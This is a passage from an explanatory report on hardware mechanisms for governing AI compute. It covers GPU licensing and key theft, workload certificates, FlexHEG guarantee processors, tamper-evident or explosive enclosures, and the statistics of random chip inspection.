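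Foster has since returned to licensing. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that he planned to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. It would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip could connect. If a GPU needed a licence only to join a network, an owner could avoid the check by keeping it off the network, but offline licensing would stop that GPU too.

### Who holds the signing key

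A thief who copied a licensor's private key could issue unlimited licences, so licensing would in effect no longer restrict any chip that trusted the key. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would cause those chips to stop when their licences ran out. An extortionist could do both by taking the key and deleting the licensor's copies. Lapsus$ tried to extort Nvidia over stolen data, but with a stolen and deleted licensing key, customers' GPUs would be shutting down during the negotiations.

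The length of the licences determines how much time the licensor has to recover from an outage. Licences like the one in Petrie's example would give it about a week, while licences issued twice a day would give it about 12 hours. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, with emergency plans to send them by satellite or deliver them on storage devices. Longer licences make an outage less dangerous, but they let a smuggler use each stolen chip for longer.

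The maker's firmware-signing key is a second target. Someone who stole it could sign firmware that lacks the licence check or firmware that disables the chip. Owners would have to install the disabling firmware, so the thief would also need to trick them into doing so or take over the maker's update service.

Both of Petrie's designs would make it difficult to recover from the theft of the licensor's private key. In the security blocks, the matching public key is wired into the silicon, where neither an owner nor the licensor can easily replace it. The chips would therefore accept licences signed with the stolen key for as long as they worked, though using different keys for different batches would limit the damage. In the firmware design, an update could change the public key, but an owner who was using the stolen key would have good reason not to install the update.

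Several organisations could share control, so that no single theft was enough. Petrie suggests requiring signatures from a fraction of approved regulators, such as two-thirds. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a separate 5% chance of losing it, and that one holder's misfortune doesn't make another's more likely. The chances of each kind of failure would then be:

| Arrangement | Thief can issue licences | Nobody can issue licences |
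|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders with copies of one key | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Three keys, all required | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Three keys, any two sufficient | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Extra copies of a signing key protect against loss but make theft easier. Requiring every holder of a separate key to sign makes theft harder, but losing one key then blocks all signing. Letting any two of three holders sign reduces both risks. If the holders were three governments, none of them could stop the chips alone, which might reassure some foreign buyers. The protection would be weaker if all three holders used equipment with the same flaw.

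The licensor couldn't keep its key locked in a safe, either, because it would need the key constantly. In the example with a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, it would have to sign 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Reusing a secret number across signatures, as Sony did with the PlayStation 3, would be just as serious a mistake here. Standard methods of calculating that number from the message avoid accidental repeats, but the licensor would have to implement them correctly.

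*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping the key in certified hardware security modules. These modules would make the key hard to copy, but the Cambridge group defeated IBM's bank module by sending it commands it was designed to accept. A licensing module would have to accept thousands of requests a second from a server, and an intruder who controlled that server might obtain valid licences without extracting the key.

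## 2024 to 2026: proving what a chip computed, and sealing the hardware

A licence controls whether a chip runs, but not what it computes. An international agreement on AI might have to cover that too, for example by capping the computation used to train any one model or requiring safety tests before release. Each government would want evidence that its rivals were complying, while keeping its own models, data and code secret. Workload certificates are an attempt to meet both needs. The chip signs a record of its work, and a verifier checks the record against the rules.

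### What goes into a certificate

Baker and colleagues outline a design that works roughly like this:

1. The developer loads a job onto a cluster of AI chips. It declares whether the job trains a model or runs one, and where in memory the model and data will be.
2. Software that secure boot has already checked watches the job and compares it with the declaration.
3. The software tests the model against the agreed rules, or saves the data for a later test.
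4. The cluster signs a certificate that links the model to particular code and data and gives the number of chip-hours the job took.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the contents with the rules.

A developer could hide a forbidden job by throwing away its certificate, so the verifier also checks whether the certificates account for all the GPU-hours available. Suppose 10,000 GPUs run for 30 days, or 7.2 million GPU-hours, but the certificates cover only 5.2 million. If each GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, the missing 2 million hours amount to 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a third of 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But a developer who hid that much every month would pass 10²⁵ in the fourth month.

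Step 2 is an unsolved problem even without tampering. A developer could disguise a trained model as harmless-looking output, so the software has to track what happens inside the cluster as well as what goes in and out. If the software describes the job incorrectly, the chip will still put a valid signature on that description.

AICert, an open-source tool from the company Mithril Security, implements a limited version of the idea. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* warned that the tool was still under development and unfit for production use as of August 2025.

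### What one stolen key could hide

An owner with a copied key can fake the location of one GPU. The developer in the example could use a key that signs workload certificates to falsely certify that the missing 2 million hours were used to run a chatbot.

The number of keys the developer would need to extract depends on the design. If each GPU signs for its own hours, one key can account for at most 720 hours in 30 days, so the developer would need keys from about 2,800 GPUs. If one processor signs for the whole cluster, a single key might be enough. That design would be a bad choice for today's servers because, as TEE.fail showed, an owner can cheaply extract an Intel processor's key. Schneier remarked that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

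Under either design, one stolen key would be enough to make some false claims. For instance, a safety test might run on a single machine, so someone with one stolen key could certify that a dangerous model had passed.

The opponent may also be a state, with more money than any smuggler and perhaps its own chip industry. The verifier has less room for error. An export-control agency expects to lose some chips and tries to limit the losses. A government that had stopped its own AI project because of a rival's certificates would be relying on all of them, and discovering one forgery would give it reason to doubt the rest.

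### Why Baker and colleagues want separate devices

Baker and colleagues require the chip to have secure boot that is at least tamper-evident and a private key that the owner can't read or overwrite without leaving traces. They would also like full tamper resistance and confidential computing, which would let a verifier test a model without seeing it, but they don't consider either essential.

The paper lists several obstacles, including hardware security's mixed track record, owners who control the building where the chips run, and silicon flaws that nobody can repair after manufacture. The verifier may also distrust the company that designed the chip, and probably would in an agreement between the United States and China.

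A verifier that distrusts the designer would need to see the design, check it for deliberate flaws, and then take random chips apart to confirm that the factory had followed it. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, and technicians would have to strip and photograph them one at a time. The designer also normally holds the key that approves new firmware, so somebody would have to revoke that key and give the authority to a party both sides trusted. Even then, malicious firmware might misreport its state, because secure boot relies on the firmware to report on itself.

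Baker and colleagues expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws that let owners get around them, unless there is a major effort to prevent this, which might include replacing millions of chips. They don't rule out that existing mechanisms are secure enough.

They propose watching the chips from outside instead. Network taps would record samples of the data passing between chips or servers, and sensors would measure things like power use. Inspectors could then rerun parts of a declared job on computers they trust and check whether the results match. Both sides could examine the devices' design in advance, and installers could add the devices to chips already in use.

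The devices would still sit in the owner's data centre and need to resist tampering by the owner, but they would be easier to protect than the GPUs. A monitoring device can be simple, run cool and come from a supplier the verifier trusts, which makes it more like an IBM 4758 than a GPU. If someone finds a flaw, the device can be replaced without replacing a $30,000 chip.

A sensor on the power supply can't determine exactly what a chip computed, so a small amount of hidden work could go unnoticed. A tap recording 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. The most revealing taps would be on the links between individual chips, but installing them would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

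Baker and colleagues therefore recommend six layers of verification: the chips' own features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 40% chance of missing a violation and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it 0.4% of the time (0.4⁶). If one flawed security component let the owner defeat all three technical layers, the figure would rise to 6.4% (0.4³). Using the same security chip in every device would make such a shared failure more likely.

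The layers that rely on people don't depend on any key. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, so hiding a violation would have required many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the work.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Surveys from 2024 and 2026 both found that most of this technology isn't ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) concluded that the vast majority of the approaches they examined needed years of research. They were still fairly hopeful, because physical access can often substitute for technology. For example, inspectors who can visit a data centre and count the chips don't need on-chip reporting.

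*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms in April 2026, and the ones that treaties would need most were among the least mature. It rated physical inspection as already deployable, but classed workload attestation, cryptographic proof of training and sealed monitoring processors as plausible ideas without working prototypes.

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of such features. According to the same survey, CNAS expects another four years to pass before enough chips have them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reached a similar result with a different method. They estimated one to four years to change the leading designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones at the frontier of AI. If chipmakers started serious work at the beginning of 2027, by these estimates they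 would finish between late 2030 and early 2035.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight treaty proposals. Seven included on-site inspectors, and four included on-chip verification.

### FlexHEG

The best-developed plan for a sealed monitoring processor is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, described a separate processor that would check whether each program complied with agreed rules, inside an enclosure that would disable the AI chip if anyone tampered with it. The memo's standard was that even a highly sophisticated attacker should have "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without ruining the chip. The hope was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

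*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funding agency ARIA, expanded the idea. Its "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can monitor everything that enters or leaves. It could certify that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large jobs.

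Counting operations across thousands of chips can count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back with a total of 3,000. If A adds its own 2,000 to that total, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with a separate entry for every chip that contributed. The processor sends the whole list along with the data, and the receiving processor keeps the higher figure for each chip. A's list then has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. Even with a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes.

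A developer might disguise the results of an earlier job as ordinary data, which would restart the operation count at zero. Petrie and Aarne suggest delaying the entry of large amounts of unexplained data. If the limit were 10²⁶ operations per job and the delay three months, a developer who chained ten jobs to reach 10²⁷ would spend more than two years waiting.

The count is only as reliable as the least secure processor in the cluster. Someone who copied one guarantee processor's key could imitate that processor, attach a nearly empty list to data that had taken an enormous amount of computation to produce, and pass the data to uncompromised chips, which would accept it. The design therefore needs the enclosure as well as the processor.

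### Enclosures that erase their keys

In the simplest version, sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion and trigger a circuit that wipes the signing key. The idea is much older than AI. *Tamper Resistance* mentions mechanical cipher machines that lost their key settings when someone opened the case, and Russian code sheets printed on material that burned furiously.

Erasing the key is enough if the verifier only wants to know about past work, since a chip without a key can't sign false certificates. But the chip can still compute, so if the agreement restricts what the owner does in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip too. Otherwise a government could break the seals on the day it decided to leave the agreement and keep using the chips. Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to disable a chip, including a voltage surge and many tiny one-way switches built into the silicon. The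 switches would be very effective, but chipmakers would have to design them in from the start.

Another option is a circuit that measures the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure wall and calculates the key from them. Cutting the mesh destroys the key, and the design needs no battery. However, the calculation may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks, and the key still has to pass through ordinary circuits whenever the chip uses it.

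In April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines were selling four devices with FIPS 140 level 4 certificates. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them, but thought that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures. Nobody could estimate the cost of defeating each additional enclosure, which is *m* in the earlier formula for cost per chip.

Weaker designs have failed. *Tamper Resistance* reports that in 2018 Sergei Skorobogatov exposed a working, battery-powered chip that the maker of a banking device had protected with wires embedded in epoxy.

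AI chips are also poorly suited to sealing. A single Nvidia B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to cross the enclosure wall to cool it, and every opening is a possible way in. The chips also fail. If each GPU had a 3% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), an enclosure of eight would have a 22% chance of containing at least one failed GPU by the end of that year, and a sealed rack of 72 would have an 89% chance. Repairs would give the owner's engineers a legitimate reason to open the enclosure, while keeping it sealed would mean buying spare GPUs or running with fewer.

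Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible but concede that early versions may have to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne recommend starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they think would take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt from existing methods. Their whole programme would cost $10 million to $100 million. Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware mechanisms more generally.

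At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement posted on the forum LessWrong by jonathan h, the company describes a product that stops even nanometre-scale changes to a chip, but it was still hiring engineers to design and prototype that product. Petrie and Aarne's plan calls for outside experts to attack the finished enclosure, but nobody appears to have published the results of such a test on an enclosure built for AI chips.

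### Blowing up the GPU

A talk at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, proposed a cruder response to tampering, in which a small explosive charge next to the chip would destroy it and any secrets inside. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation paid for the work, and licensed specialists handled the explosives.

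The team ran eight tests on an old Nvidia GPU model. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and in the other three the chip survived or the result was unclear. The talk described the method as suitable for immediate deployment, which seems inconsistent with those results. The successful tests do suggest that a well-placed charge can destroy the chip, but the team tested only the destruction and left connecting it to a tamper sensor for later work.

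Military equipment already uses something similar. *Tamper Resistance* describes memory chips sealed in steel cans with a charge calculated to destroy the chip without any gas escaping. Such a charge would be more dangerous in a data centre, because technicians work near the equipment every day. The operator would need permits, trained staff and a container that kept the blast inside.

False alarms would be worse with explosives than with key erasure. If one enclosure in 10,000 went off by mistake each year, a company with 100,000 GPUs would have about ten accidental explosions a year. The ruined chips would cost about $300,000, which such a company could afford, but it might be harder to persuade its staff and insurers to accept the explosions.

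### Relying on seals instead

If nobody can build an enclosure that keeps a state out, a verifier could settle for one that shows when somebody has opened it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such tamper evidence is the right standard for governance, and compares it to nuclear inspections, which combine seals, cameras and visits. Baker and colleagues would pair tamper evidence with inspections of random samples.

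Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing tamper-indicating seals and found that attackers could defeat them quickly with simple tools. Petrie and Aarne cite this work and acknowledge that even some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. *Tamper Resistance* quotes Johnston's view that the more high technology a security device uses, the less careful thought has gone into it.

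Payment terminals, which shops use to read bank cards, did no better, even though their cases are supposed to reveal or prevent tampering. In 2008 Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Ross Anderson showed that someone with basic technical skills could tap card details and PINs in two widely used, certified models. The manufacturers had protected some parts of the terminal well but left the connection to the card exposed.

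These results show that a skilled person can defeat one seal or one terminal. Petrie and Aarne reply that doing this unnoticed to a large share of the chips in a data centre would be much harder, especially with cameras running all day and several kinds of seal. That seems right as long as somebody competent is watching. *Tamper Resistance* casts doubt on the guards who accompany repair engineers to bank security modules, since a guard on the minimum wage can't tell whether a specialist is repairing exotic equipment or attacking it.

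### What random inspection adds

The earlier formula for finding missing chips also works for altered ones, except that an inspector may look at an altered chip without noticing anything wrong. If *d* is the chance of recognising an alteration, *f* the fraction of chips altered and *n* the number examined, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *f* × *d*)ⁿ

If the owner of a site with 10,000 chips has altered 100 of them, *f* is 0.01. If inspectors examine 300 chips and recognise an altered chip half the time, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or 78%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

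| Altered chips | Inspectors recognise all | Recognise half | Recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 26% | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

Even mediocre seals work well against an owner who has to alter 1,000 chips, but nothing in the table works against an owner who has to alter only one. Whether inspection can help therefore depends largely on how the certificates are designed. If each GPU signs for its own hours, an owner has to alter thousands of chips to hide a large training run, and inspectors will almost certainly find some of them. If one key can sign for a whole cluster, or certify a safety test by itself, the owner has to alter only the chip that holds it, and 300 inspections will probably miss that chip.

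Repeated visits improve the odds of detection, but by less than the formula implies. The formula treats each inspection as an independent chance to detect an altered chip, whereas a good enough forgery of a seal would pass every time. Johnston's results suggest that *d* could be close to zero for a seal that the owner has learned to defeat, and inspecting more chips would not make up for that.

Avellar proposes random return requests, which require the owner to send back particular chips at short notice, and rates them as highly effective. She suggests them for checking that chips haven't been smuggled, but a laboratory could also open the returned chips and look for damage that an inspector wouldn't see in a rack.

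The verifier would also have to collect every broken chip and revoke its key. At a hypothetical failure rate of 3% a year, a site with 10,000 GPUs would scrap about 300 annually, and an owner who ruined a few while extracting their keys could pass them off as ordinary failures.

Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar, the alleged scheme used dummy servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar recommends checking the identity of everyone present, inspecting the labels for tampering and confirming that the machines work. Having each machine sign a random number would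 expose an ordinary dummy, but not one containing a copied key.

If certificates and inspections don't settle a doubt, the verifier can ask for the power to be cut. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as reliable in the worst case, because an operator can switch off every chip in a building from one place and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. A shutdown involves no key, but the owner loses all use of the chips, which workload certificates are supposed to prevent.

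Shutdowns, certificates and seals all work only at sites the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's estimate that the world had 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. They conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.
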